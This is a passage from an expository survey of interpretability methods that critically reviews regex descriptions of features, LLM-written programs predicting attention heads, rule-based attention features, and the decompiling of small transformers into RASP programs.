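Features with several unrelated triggers cause a different problem. A vertical bar can join two topics, as in `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`. For more complex features, the explainer model produced long lists of alternatives, such as "by", an opening bracket, "last" and "then". Such a list can be precise, since each item is an exact string, but it gives no basis for predicting which new strings will activate the feature. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that these expressions are often incoherent and that semantic regexes don't solve the problem.

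Ordinary regexes run directly on text, so they need no oracle and their predictions don't depend on a reader. In *Routing Without Embeddings*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 16,384 features of Gemma-2 into 128 groups and had a Claude model write a regex for each group. They kept the version of each regex whose matches best tracked how often the group's features were active. But they told Claude to look for surface patterns such as punctuation and capitals, and a single regex had to stand for as many as 439 features.

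They used the 128 regexes to choose which of several language models should answer each question. The chosen models' answers scored 76.43 percent on average, compared with 76.41 percent when the choice relied on the best neural network they tried, and 73.50 percent when the single best model answered everything. This shows that surface patterns are enough for that task, but not that the regexes describe the features well, because simple counts of words and character sequences, which involve no features, reached 75.70 percent.

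## Attention heads rewritten as Python programs

A regex can be run on text without a person interpreting it, but it specifies only which strings match. An attention head is more complicated because, at every position, it divides its weight among all the positions it can draw on. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python functions that predict these weights from the text alone. Python functions aren't limited to a fixed list of concepts, unlike the formulas used to describe neurons in an earlier paper Andreas co-wrote, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The weights a function computes can also replace the head's own while the network runs.

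### Writing a program for a head

For a text of *n* tokens, a head's attention weights form an *n* × *n* table called the attention matrix. Row *i* lists how much the token at position *i* draws on each position, and every row adds up to 1. Hayes and colleagues recorded these matrices on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, because a head's behavior is easier to isolate in simple text. They covered every head in BERT-base (144 heads), GPT-2 small (144), TinyLlama-1.1B (704), and Llama-3B (672).

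For each head, the researchers kept the strongest 2.5 percent of the weights and listed them as pairs of tokens in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. From this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a function that takes a text and returns a matrix. They compared the function's predictions with the real matrices, showed Claude the best and worst examples, and asked for one revision. They kept whichever version did better on held-out text. The full library has 1,664 programs, one for each head, and cost about $150.

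A very simple program of this kind could read:

```
def head(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[:, 0] = 1
    return A
```

The program makes every token put all its attention weight on the first token of the text. This hypothesis is completely precise because it fixes all *n*² weights for any text. Some programs also use the language-analysis libraries spaCy or NLTK, for example to find the subject of a sentence. The result then depends on how the library analyses the sentence, but everyone who runs the same version gets the same answer. A fixed oracle would make a semantic regex formal in the same way.

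### Scoring the overlap

Hayes and colleagues score a program by intersection over union, the measure that Mu and Andreas used for pixels, adapted here to weights. If *A* is the real matrix and *Â* the predicted one,

IoU = Σ min(*A*ᵢⱼ, *Â*ᵢⱼ) / Σ max(*A*ᵢⱼ, *Â*ᵢⱼ)

where both sums run over all the cells. Suppose one row of the real matrix is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the program above predicts (1, 0, 0). The smaller numbers in each column add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the row's IoU is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54.

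The program put 70 percent of the weight in the right place, but misplaced weight counts twice in the IoU, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. If the program's rows also add up to 1 and *m* is the average share of correctly placed weight, the IoU is *m*/(2 − *m*). An IoU of 0.79 therefore means about 88 percent of the weight is in the right place, and an IoU of 0.4 means about 57 percent is.

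Hayes and colleagues chose the best program in the library for each head. The main text reports a mean IoU of 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama-3B, but the appendix reports 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama. The abstract gives a median of at most about 0.70, which is consistent with Llama-3B's mean of 0.79 only if the better half of its heads average at least 0.88. Yet the appendix describes Llama-3B's matches as generally moderate and weaker than GPT-2's best ones. TinyLlama scores higher than GPT-2 in both sets of figures, but the claim that fit keeps improving with model size is less secure.

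All of these scores are well above the scores for random or uniform attention. BERT did worst, with a low IoU for most heads. Hayes and colleagues suggest that its heads are harder to predict because its tokens can attend in both directions, while tokens in the other three models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. Many heads in all four models remain unexplained, and a substantial fraction score below 0.4.

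### Programs written for other heads

For 95.8 percent of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 percent in TinyLlama, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. Only six heads in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama had their own program as the best. Randomly shuffling each model's programs among its heads would give one head per model its best program on average. By this measure, seeing a particular TinyLlama head's attention did not help Claude describe that head.

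The best program in the library was usually much better than the head's own program, not a near-duplicate of it. Switching from a head's own program to the best one raised the mean IoU by 0.15 in GPT-2 and by 0.39 in TinyLlama. The programs written for TinyLlama's heads scored only 0.28 to 0.35 on those heads, depending on which set of means is right.

Reusing a program for several heads is not a problem in itself. If many heads do the same job, one program should fit them all, and a program that also fits heads it wasn't written for is less likely to reflect chance patterns in the examples it was written from. Hayes and colleagues needed fewer than 1,000 programs to cover the heads of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B.

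The highest-scoring program can be misleading as an explanation of the head. For example, a program might link verbs to their subjects and send every other token to the first position. In a text with few verbs, it could score highest for a head that only attends to the first position. Its code and comments would then wrongly suggest that the head responds to grammar. A researcher could test for this by deleting the verb rule and checking whether the score falls.

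The same caution applies to the paper's map of GPT-2, in which first-token programs dominate the early layers and syntactic programs are more common in the middle layers. A language model sorted the programs into six categories using their docstrings, the short English descriptions at the top of each function. The map therefore depends on free text, and Hayes and colleagues warn that these coarse categories may hide large differences in behaviour.

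### Running the network with programs in place of attention

In the replacement test, Hayes and colleagues overwrote each chosen head's attention matrix with its program's output, starting with the heads whose programs fit best and adding more. They then measured the increase in perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. With a quarter of the heads replaced, they report an average increase as low as 16 percent, which would raise perplexity from 10 to 11.6.

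They compared this with two alternatives. In the first, each head received a program from the wrong category, and perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. This shows that the network does not tolerate just any pattern, but this alternative is easy to beat. A head with the wrong program copies information from the wrong places and adds it to the input of every later layer, which can do more harm than a head that adds nothing.

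The second alternative was to delete the heads by setting their contribution to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs raised perplexity less than deletion did at every level of replacement. In TinyLlama, the effects were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted, so a small increase in perplexity up to that point is no evidence for TinyLlama's programs.

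Hayes and colleagues also tested the altered models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, everyday physics, social situations, and causes and effects. Replacing up to 30 or 40 percent of the heads did not significantly lower the scores. But deleting the same heads gave nearly the same scores until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. For GPT-2, the benchmark scores at 30 to 40 percent replacement therefore don't show that the programs are right, because the model scores about the same without them. Some models improved slightly when few heads were replaced, and Hayes and colleagues suspect that the improvement may have come from removing the original heads.

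### Why so many heads can go

A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, which carry the information each position contributes. The weights must add up to 1, even when no position is relevant. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, describe the first token as a dumping ground for the surplus weight. Its value vector is often close to zero, so a head that attends almost entirely to it outputs almost nothing.

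These heads are the easiest to describe in code, since the five-line program above fits them well, and they are also among the easiest to remove. A test that starts with the best-fitting heads therefore replaces them early. Hayes and colleagues interpret the TinyLlama result this way, and think the programs' advantage comes from the heads replaced later. They also found that replacing heads with a higher IoU harmed the model less. Part of that correlation may have the same cause, because replacing a head that contributes nothing with anything else that contributes nothing has little effect on the model.

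In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) switched off attention heads that seemed inactive on each input and measured accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Across 14 models, they could switch off about 12 percent of the heads on average and keep accuracy within 1 percent of the original.

Sok and colleagues permanently removed the heads that attended most to the first token and found that this worsened perplexity more than benchmark scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a quarter of the heads lowered average accuracy from 67.3 to 63.1 percent but raised perplexity from 7.7 to 20.6. Multiple-choice questions don't measure much of what those heads do, which may explain why in GPT-2 perplexity distinguished replacing heads with programs from deleting them, while the benchmarks didn't.

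However, a head that attends mostly to the first token isn't always idle. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got better results when they chose which heads to switch off by the size of their output instead of by their attention. In OLMo-2-7B, they could switch off 8.3 percent of the heads using their best measure, but only 0.4 percent using attention to the first token.

The overlap score has a weakness in that it treats every unit of weight alike. Suppose a head's real weights are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the first token's value vector is zero. The five-line program predicts (1, 0, 0) and gets an IoU of 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, but the head's entire output comes from the 0.1 on the second token, which the program missed. Hayes and colleagues found many cases in Llama-3B where attention goes mainly to the first token but occasionally serves some other function.

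Even if replacing a head with a program works clearly better than deleting it, the network may need only a typical attention pattern from that head, not one that depends on the text. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested this on BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They replaced heads' attention matrices with constant ones, each the head's average over many texts, and trained a small classifier on the results. Replacing half of the matrices lowered scores little or not at all, and replacing all of them lowered scores by 8 percent on average.

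The constant patterns also did far better than deletion. On a task that involves finding names in text, RoBERTa scored 0.92 with its normal attention, 0.89 with constant patterns in every head and 0.57 with all attention set to zero. So a replacement can do much better than deletion without responding to the text. Hayes and colleagues didn't compare their programs with constant averages, so it isn't clear how much of the programs' success comes from their rules about words and grammar. The models that Hassid and colleagues tested are older, though, and the stronger ones lost more when their attention became constant, so constant patterns might work less well in a newer model.

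### Where a head looks and what it copies

Hayes and colleagues call their replacement an interchange intervention, citing work by Geiger and colleagues. An interchange intervention, however, uses values from a second input to test whether a hypothesis predicts a change in the output. Here the program reads the same text as the network, and the output should ideally stay the same.

The replacement test can therefore show that a program is good enough on ordinary text, but not what the network would do with an attention pattern that the text would never produce. Researchers could test that by giving a head the pattern it had on another sentence of the same length. The program could supply the pattern, but it couldn't predict the new output, because it covers only where the head attends. The weights that determine what the head copies from there, and everything else, remain in the network.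 Extracting a program from a whole model's weights is a larger task.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for inspecting attention heads, describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". The head finds this position by matching the "ee" sound at the end of a line, then copies the line break, which makes the model more likely to start a new line. A Python program that describes the rhyme could predict the head's attention perfectly, but it wouldn't specify what the head copies from that position.

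The choice of texts also limits what the programs can describe. Luger and colleagues found a head with three apparently unrelated functions. It connects the parts of long words that the model splits into several tokens, connects one line break to an earlier one, and connects the two parts of a year such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". Simple stories contain few years, so a program based on them could easily leave out the year function and still score well.

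Exact code makes mistakes easy to find. All the years from 1000 to 1999 split the same way, so the obvious rule covers all of them. But when Luger and colleagues tried one year after another in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. A program with the obvious rule is wrong for the 13 years from 1987 to 1999, and anyone can find these errors by running it. By contrast, Luger and colleagues say they don't have a crisp enough hypothesis to test for another head, which seems to pick out relevant content.

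Other heads are hard to describe using only the words of a text. One head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in a passage about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the "a", and the later head seems to connect a country with something that doesn't belong to it. When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A Python program could in principle predict this from the text, which determines everything in the network. But it would have to identify Zambian charities and track what the earlier head did, and a short function based on pairs of tokens is unlikely to include that much.

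### Rules that cover both halves

An earlier attempt to describe attention in a formal language did include each head's output. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and derived rules for when each output feature is active. They calculated the rules from the network's weights, without using a language model to guess at a pattern.

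Each rule combines two numbers. Let *q* be a feature of the current token, *k* a feature of an earlier token and *u* the direction of the output feature. If **d** stands for a feature's direction and the *W*s are the head's own weight matrices, then

attention score(*q*, *k*) = **d**_*q*ᵀ *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K **d**_*k*

value score(*k*) = **d**_*k*ᵀ *W*_Vᵀ *u*

The attention score measures how strongly *q* makes the head attend to *k*, and the value score measures whether attending to *k* makes the output feature more active. If both are positive, they give a skip-gram rule in which *k*, followed at any distance by *q*, activates the feature. For one feature in the first layer, the best rule was "If" followed by "then", with a value score of 0.139 and an attention score of 0.132.

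An absence rule arises when *q* draws the head's attention to something with a negative value score. For example, one feature is active on "com" after "://" at the end of web addresses, but not if "twitter" appears in the text. The attention score is higher for "twitter" than for "://" (0.097 against 0.079), and the value score for "twitter" is slightly negative. Since the attention weights add up to 1, attention to "twitter" reduces attention to "://", and the feature becomes less active.

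Someone who reads only the texts that activate this feature most will rarely learn about the "twitter" exception, because texts containing the word aren't among them. The semantic regexes couldn't have stated the exception directly, since they have no NOT operator. Such exceptions seem to be common. Friedman and colleagues report in one place that over a quarter of first-layer features have an absence rule, and in another that over a third do. The share grows in higher layers.

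They tested the absence rules by taking texts that matched a skip-gram rule and adding one to four copies of the suppressing word at the start. The feature's average activation fell further with each copy, as the rules predict. They did this only for the first attention layer, where a word's features don't yet depend on the words around it, so the edit changes little apart from what the head can attend to. In a later layer, the extra words would already have altered many other activations.

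Friedman and colleagues also found a few counting rules, in which the number of occurrences matters. For example, one first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

The rules are less compact than these examples suggest. The autoencoder that describes the input has 24,576 features, which allows about 600 million pairs of *q* and *k*. Friedman and colleagues narrowed these down to 10,000 candidates for each output feature and ranked them. They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules each are enough to describe a majority of features well, with worse results in later layers. A hundred alternatives joined by "or" can be hard to sum up, like the long lists in some semantic regexes. One feature's rules pair words such as "vehicle" and "truck" with "sober" and "cruise". A person can see that they all concern cars, but the rules don't include that summary.

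After the first layer, the rules also become harder to read because *q* and *k* no longer stand for single words. Someone has to describe them, either in free text or with further rules that grow longer at every layer. Each rule also assumes that one feature at each position is enough to decide the outcome. But features that track position also influence attention, so "if" might not have the same effect on a "then" that comes much later.

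Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their scores favour recall over precision, because they compared the texts that activated each feature most with random texts that didn't activate it at all. GPT-4's neuron scores favoured recall for much the same reason. Friedman and colleagues tested the rules only as predictions of when a feature is active. They didn't run the rules in place of the heads, so nobody knows whether a network could work with them.

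## Small transformers decompiled into RASP programs

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents programs for whole networks, whereas a Python function for one attention head or a rule for one feature covers only a small part of a network's computation. The networks are small transformers, each trained on one simple task such as copying or sorting. The programs are based on RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The researchers start from a program that is equivalent to the entire network and cut it down until a person can read it. (Xinting Huang, the first author, is not the Huang who led the audit of GPT-4's neuron descriptions.)

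### A language shaped like a transformer

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. RASP programs operate on sequences as long as the input. For the word "hey", the variable `tokens` is h, e, y and `indices` is 0, 1, 2. An elementwise operation works on each position separately, as a transformer's feed-forward layers do, so `indices + 1` is 1, 2, 3. A select operation compares every pair of positions and produces a table marking the pairs that meet a condition, much as an attention head determines which positions to attend to. An aggregate operation then gives each position the average of the values at the positions selected for it.

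Reversing a word takes two lines:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "hey", `length - indices - 1` is 2, 1, 0, so the first position selects the last, the middle selects itself, and the last selects the first. The result is "yeh".

RASP leaves out operations that a transformer can't do. It has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. One position can select another based only on the values at those two positions. A short RASP program should therefore describe a computation that a transformer can do easily, and a compiler can work out how many layers and heads the program needs.

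A program that solves a task may differ from what a trained network does. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to count, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as it does. The transformer reached 99.9 percent accuracy and learned the attention patterns of their program, but it had been trained to imitate those patterns as well as to give the right answers. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the similarity between program and network varied between tasks, and that a transformer trained to reverse strings only partly matched the program's attention pattern.

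Other researchers have since defined dialects of RASP. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, restricted the language to RASP-L, in which a position can't use information from later positions, just as in GPT-style language models. Their paper is also the main source of the RASP length generalization conjecture, which holds that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. Theorists have also studied length generalization with another dialect, C-RASP, which works only with counts and true-or-false values. The conjecture suggests that transformers that succeed on longer inputs do so because they run a short program, but nobody had extracted such a program from an ordinary trained transformer.

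Researchers had connected programs and networks in other ways. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* describes an early attempt to train a model on these program-weight pairs to recover the program from the weights. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, modified the transformer so that they could convert it into readable code after training. In 2024, Michaud and colleagues distilled small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, into Python. None of this shows what an ordinary transformer does, because Tracr's networks contain a program by design and a modified transformer may learn a different solution.

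### Rewriting the whole network

Huang and colleagues translate networks into their own dialect, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). Its select operation gives each pair of positions a score instead of true or false. The aggregate operation turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 with softmax, as an attention head does. The project operation turns a variable into a score for each possible next token.

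A transformer of this kind first gives each position a vector, which is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the position. Let *t* be a list with a 1 for the current token and 0 for every other token, let *p* do the same for positions, and let *E* and *P* be the matrices that hold the network's vectors. The sum is then *Et* + *Pp*. If *M* combines the head's query and key weights, a head in the first layer scores positions *i* and *s* as

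(*Et*ᵢ + *Pp*ᵢ)ᵀ *M* (*Et*ₛ + *Pp*ₛ)
= *t*ᵢᵀ(*E*ᵀ*ME*)*t*ₛ + *t*ᵢᵀ(*E*ᵀ*MP*)*p*ₛ + *p*ᵢᵀ(*P*ᵀ*ME*)*t*ₛ + *p*ᵢᵀ(*P*ᵀ*MP*)*p*ₛ

Each of the four terms becomes a select operation with its own table. The first table, *E*ᵀ*ME*, has a row and a column for every token, so a reader can look up how strongly a 7 attends to a 3. A reader usually can't interpret the individual numbers in the network's vectors. Friedman and colleagues used nearly the same formula for their attention rules, but with autoencoder features in place of tokens.

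The translation proceeds layer by layer. It gives each route that information can take through the heads its own variable, and the network's activations at every layer are a weighted sum of these variables. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting program gives the same outputs as the network if one condition about layer normalization holds.

Layer normalization is a rescaling step that transformers apply before each attention or neuron layer. It turns an activation vector *x* into

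(*x* − *x̄*) / √(σ² + ε) · γ + β

where *x̄* is the average of the vector's entries, σ² is their variance, ε is a tiny constant and the network learns γ and β. The variance depends on the whole vector, so the effect of any one variable depends on all the others, and the sum no longer splits into separate terms. The proof therefore assumes that a fixed number can replace the division:

(*x* − *x̄*) · γ′ + β

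Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers fine-tuned language models to work this way with little loss. In their own networks, they learn the fixed numbers and then check that the network still behaves as before. The program is therefore exactly equivalent to the altered network but only approximately equivalent to the original.

The program is also far too long. A network with one layer and one head needs 13 lines, but every additional layer multiplies the number of routes. If each layer has four heads and the program also splits each layer of neurons into parts with one input each, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20,000 after four layers. Each of the four heads in the last layer needs a select operation for every pair of the 2,000 variables available to it, which makes 16 million in a program of 16,201,616 lines.

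### From 16 million lines to three

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues remove connections and check whether the output changes. They replace the information on a connection with a constant that is the same at every position and so carries no information about the input. An optimizer selects which connections to cut by minimizing the difference between the altered network's predictions and the original ones, plus a penalty for each connection left in place. It also adjusts the constants, so it can cut a connection whenever some fixed value keeps the predictions close enough. The researchers never write out all 16 million lines, because they first prune connections between whole heads and layers and expand only what is left.

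They measure success by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the shortened program and the original network agree at every position that counts in training. They choose the shortest program that matches on at least 90 percent of inputs, a threshold they say they picked by common sense. It's stricter than it looks for tasks with long outputs, because a single wrong token makes the whole input count as a mismatch. If mistakes were independent, a program that got 99.9 percent of tokens right would match on only about 90 percent of 100-token outputs. Still, a program can meet the threshold and miss a rare special case completely.

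For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, they decompiled a network with one layer and another with four. The full programs had 56 and 16,201,616 lines, and both shrank to equivalent three-line programs. Without a setting that makes it ignore special markers, the program is:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
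```

The empty brackets mean every position gets the same weight, so `a1` holds the frequency of each letter so far. The second line uses these frequencies as scores for the next token, so the program predicts the most frequent letter.

The expression `inp==out` is a primitive. It stands for a simple table, with large values on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, that the researchers used to replace a table of numbers the network had learned. Their library also includes tables that select the previous position, every third position or a particular marker. For the layers of neurons, it includes functions such as one that keeps only the largest entry of a vector. An automatic search tries the primitives one at a time and keeps those that don't lower match accuracy much.

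In the published programs, primitives replace 34 percent of the select operations, 30 percent of the project operations and 19 percent of the neuron layers. No primitive fits the rest, so a person has to interpret them from heat maps and sample inputs. In the sorting program, for example, one table has its largest values where a number is slightly larger than the current one. Huang and colleagues describe the operation as favouring the smallest number above the current one. Their description is a free-text explanation of part of a formal program, and a reader can check it against the table, which is the actual hypothesis.

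Substituting primitives can also make a program less faithful. One program for finding the more common bit in three interleaved strings matched the network on 92 percent of inputs before the substitution and 80 percent after. For a program that counts from one number to another, agreement fell from 94 to 86 percent. Both programs count as successes because they passed the threshold before the substitution, but their more readable versions would fail it.

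### Copying a string without repeated tokens

One extracted program copies a string in which no token occurs twice. The network sees a start marker, the string and a separator, and must then output the string again, followed by an end marker. With the markers written as words, the program is:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q), special_op=(k==start))
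a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out), special_op=(uniform selection))
logits2 = project(op=favour_end)
prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

The letter `q` stands for the position that is looking for information and `k` for the position it might draw on. The table follows the program on the string 7, 3, 5:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
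| Token | start | 7 | 3 | 5 | separator | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Previous token (`a1`) | start | start | 7 | 3 | 5 | separator | 7 | 3 |
| Predicted next token | | | | | 7 | 3 | 5 | end |

The first two lines record, at each position, the token just before it. The start marker has nothing before it, so its record is itself. The next two lines look for an earlier position whose record equals the current token and fetch the token there. At position 5, the current token is 7. Position 2 has 7 as its record and contains a 3, so the program outputs 3. Likewise, it outputs 5 after the 3.

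At the separator, the program looks for positions whose record is the start marker and finds positions 0 and 1, which contain the start marker and the 7. The fifth line ignores markers, so only the 7 gets a high score. At position 7, the program looks for the record 5 and finds the separator, which the fifth line also ignores. No token then gets a high score from `logits1`, so the small preference for the end marker in `logits2` determines the output, and the copying stops.

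Interpretability researchers had already found this mechanism in transformers and call it an induction head. Theorists had also proposed that a transformer would use it to copy such strings. The method recovered it automatically as a working seven-line program that matches the network on 94 percent of inputs.

The program also predicts how the network should behave on inputs outside the task. In the string 7, 3, 7, 5, two positions have 7 as their record, one containing a 3 and the other a 5. After the first 7, the program therefore gives 3 and 5 equal scores. If the network copied such strings with high confidence, the program would be an incomplete description of its computation.

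### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they tried many designs and kept the network that did best on long inputs, along with some others for comparison. They count a network as generalizing if it is completely right on at least 90 percent of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens.

| Kind of task | Generalized to long inputs | Decompiled | Did not generalize | Decompiled |
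|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as all strings with an even number of *a*'s. In the formal-language tasks, the network must predict at each step which symbols may come next. The algorithmic tasks that failed were adding binary numbers, copying strings with repetitions, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even.

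For the algorithmic tasks, the association between generalizing and decompiling is strong. If the eight successful decompilations had been distributed at random among the eleven tasks, they would have matched the eight tasks that generalized 1 time in 165. The formal languages provide less evidence, since all three languages that didn't generalize would be among the eight failures by chance about 1 time in 12. One of those three also narrowly missed the cutoff for generalizing, at 88.3 percent.

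The pattern has exceptions among networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Huang and colleagues trained ten such networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. On the task with three interleaved strings, none of the ten generalized, but two could be decompiled. On copying strings in which only pairs of tokens are unique, all ten generalized, but only seven could be decompiled. Judging from the totals for each task, at least six of the 80 networks either generalized or could be decompiled, but not both.

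Part of the association comes from the test itself. A program had to match the network on all lengths up to 150, including lengths at which a network that doesn't generalize makes erratic mistakes. Few short programs could reproduce those mistakes. To check this, the researchers took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on longer inputs, and required a match only up to 50. The method could then decompile three of them but not the other three, so some networks solve a task almost perfectly within their training range even though this method can't find a short program that matches them.

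### What would count against the method or the conjecture

A single extracted program is easy to refute because it specifies an output for every input it can read, but the broader claim that networks that generalize run short programs is harder. Huang and colleagues argue that nobody should expect to decompile a network that doesn't generalize, since it probably relies on rough heuristics. They regard their failures on such networks as a scientific insight rather than a failure of the method.

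They may be right, but a failed run would look the same if the network contained a short program and the method missed it. To tell these cases apart, researchers could try the method on networks that certainly contain a short program. Tracr can produce such networks, and other researchers have recovered programs from them using other methods. If decompilation failed on these networks, the method would be at fault. Success would be less conclusive, because compiled weights may be tidier than trained ones.

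The method doesn't produce a short program for every network. It failed on most checkpoints from the training of two copying networks, including some that were over 99 percent accurate on short strings. By contrast, the scores for automated English descriptions often failed a comparable check on random networks.

The most informative failures are the five formal languages on which the network generalized perfectly but could not be decompiled:

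| Language | Which strings belong to it |
|---|---|
| Tomita 4 | strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row |
| D₃ | balanced brackets, nested at most three deep |
| (aaaa)* | *a* repeated, in multiples of four |
| (abab)* | "abab" repeated any number of times |
| {0,1,2}\*02\* | strings in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0 |

All five failed when the researchers replaced the division in layer normalization with a fixed number. Yet at least one of these languages, D₃ (brackets nested up to three deep), has a short program. Huang and colleagues decompiled networks for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep. The program for four deep allows another opening bracket whenever the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones is less than 4, and changing the 4 to a 3 gives a program for D₃. The network trained on D₃ must therefore either work differently or carry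 out a similar program in a way that needs normal layer normalization, which D-RASP can't express.

To investigate the second possibility, the researchers pruned the networks that had failed at this step with their layer normalization intact. Most still needed a large share of their connections. This suggests that the language isn't the only problem, although a network with many connections could still be carrying out a simple rule redundantly.

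The results rule out the claim that every transformer that generalizes can be turned into a short D-RASP program. Huang and colleagues claim only that such programs often exist, and the results support this on 17 of the 22 tasks where transformers generalized. But "often" is loose enough that several more failures would not have refuted the claim. A stricter version would state in advance which tasks should yield short programs and what share of failures would refute it.

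The fifth language challenges the conjecture more directly. Theorists have shown that C-RASP can't express it, so the failure to decompile the network agrees with the theory. But if generalization depends on having a C-RASP program, the network should not have generalized, yet it got every long string right. Huang and colleagues suggest that their test strings were too easy, and earlier researchers did find that transformers make mistakes on harder ones. Testing the same network on harder strings, such as ones with very long runs of 2s, would check this. If it still made no mistakes, that would be good evidence against the conjecture.

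The conjecture could also fail in the other direction, if transformers didn't generalize on a task that has a short program. The ten networks trained on interleaved strings, all of one design, didn't generalize, but a network with a different design did and yielded a seven-line program. The ten failures contradict the paper's version of the conjecture, which is that a transformer "will generalize" if the task has a short program. They don't contradict the version in Bakalova (2026), a plain-language summary with the same title as the paper, which is that a transformer is "more likely" to generalize on such a task.

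### One program for every length

The usual alternative to a program is a circuit, a diagram of the connections in a network that matter for some behaviour. A circuit normally applies to inputs of one length and form. In the copying task, the two tokens that determine the next output could be anywhere in the string, so a circuit would connect the output to every position. The program needs only one select and one aggregate operation, which work whether the string has 5 tokens or 150. Each line of the program also specifies an operation, while a circuit shows which connections matter but not what each part computes.

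Programs can also show that two networks do the same computation in different places. The ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different pruned circuits but all decompiled to the same program. A program doesn't depend on which head or layer performs each step, although the decompiler still records where in the network each line comes from.

This work covers only small networks, with at most four layers and four heads per layer, each trained on a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues had not decompiled a language model by mid-2026. In their conference slides, they consider it unlikely that a short RASP program could describe a whole language model, but possible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks. Researchers have found induction heads in real language models, which supports this possibility. Weiss and colleagues made the stronger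 claim in 2021 that nobody can write out a strong language model in any programming language.

One obstacle to analyzing a language model this way is the size of the tables, which have a row and a column for each token. This is manageable with an alphabet of about 150 numbers, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single table would have 2.5 billion entries, too many to read without a summary. The more basic obstacle is meaning, because the library has no primitive that corresponds to sarcasm or to a musician's name. Copying, sorting and counting don't require such primitives, since they depend only on which tokens are equal, larger or earlier. An analysis of a language model would need either much larger tables or English labels.

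### Different programs with the same behaviour

Two different programs can give the same output on every input, as with the rival hypotheses about the adder. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four sort the list and check the result, and two count to detect duplicates. They turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants that run the same program with different weights and designs. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate, so accuracy hardly distinguishes one program from another.

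Sun and Toneva use activations to test whether two networks run the same program. To compare networks A and B, they alter parts of A that don't affect its behaviour, producing a variant that still runs A's program. Then they measure whether the variant's activations are closer to A's or to B's. They do the same starting from B and repeat the procedure many times. If both networks run the same program, the variants should be closer to their own original only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variants are always closer to their own original, the score is 0. Networks with the same program scored high. The score averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

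The method also works on language models, because nobody has to write the program down. In a task that required completing a sentence with the right person's name, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier research had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The score can show that two networks work alike, but not how either one works.

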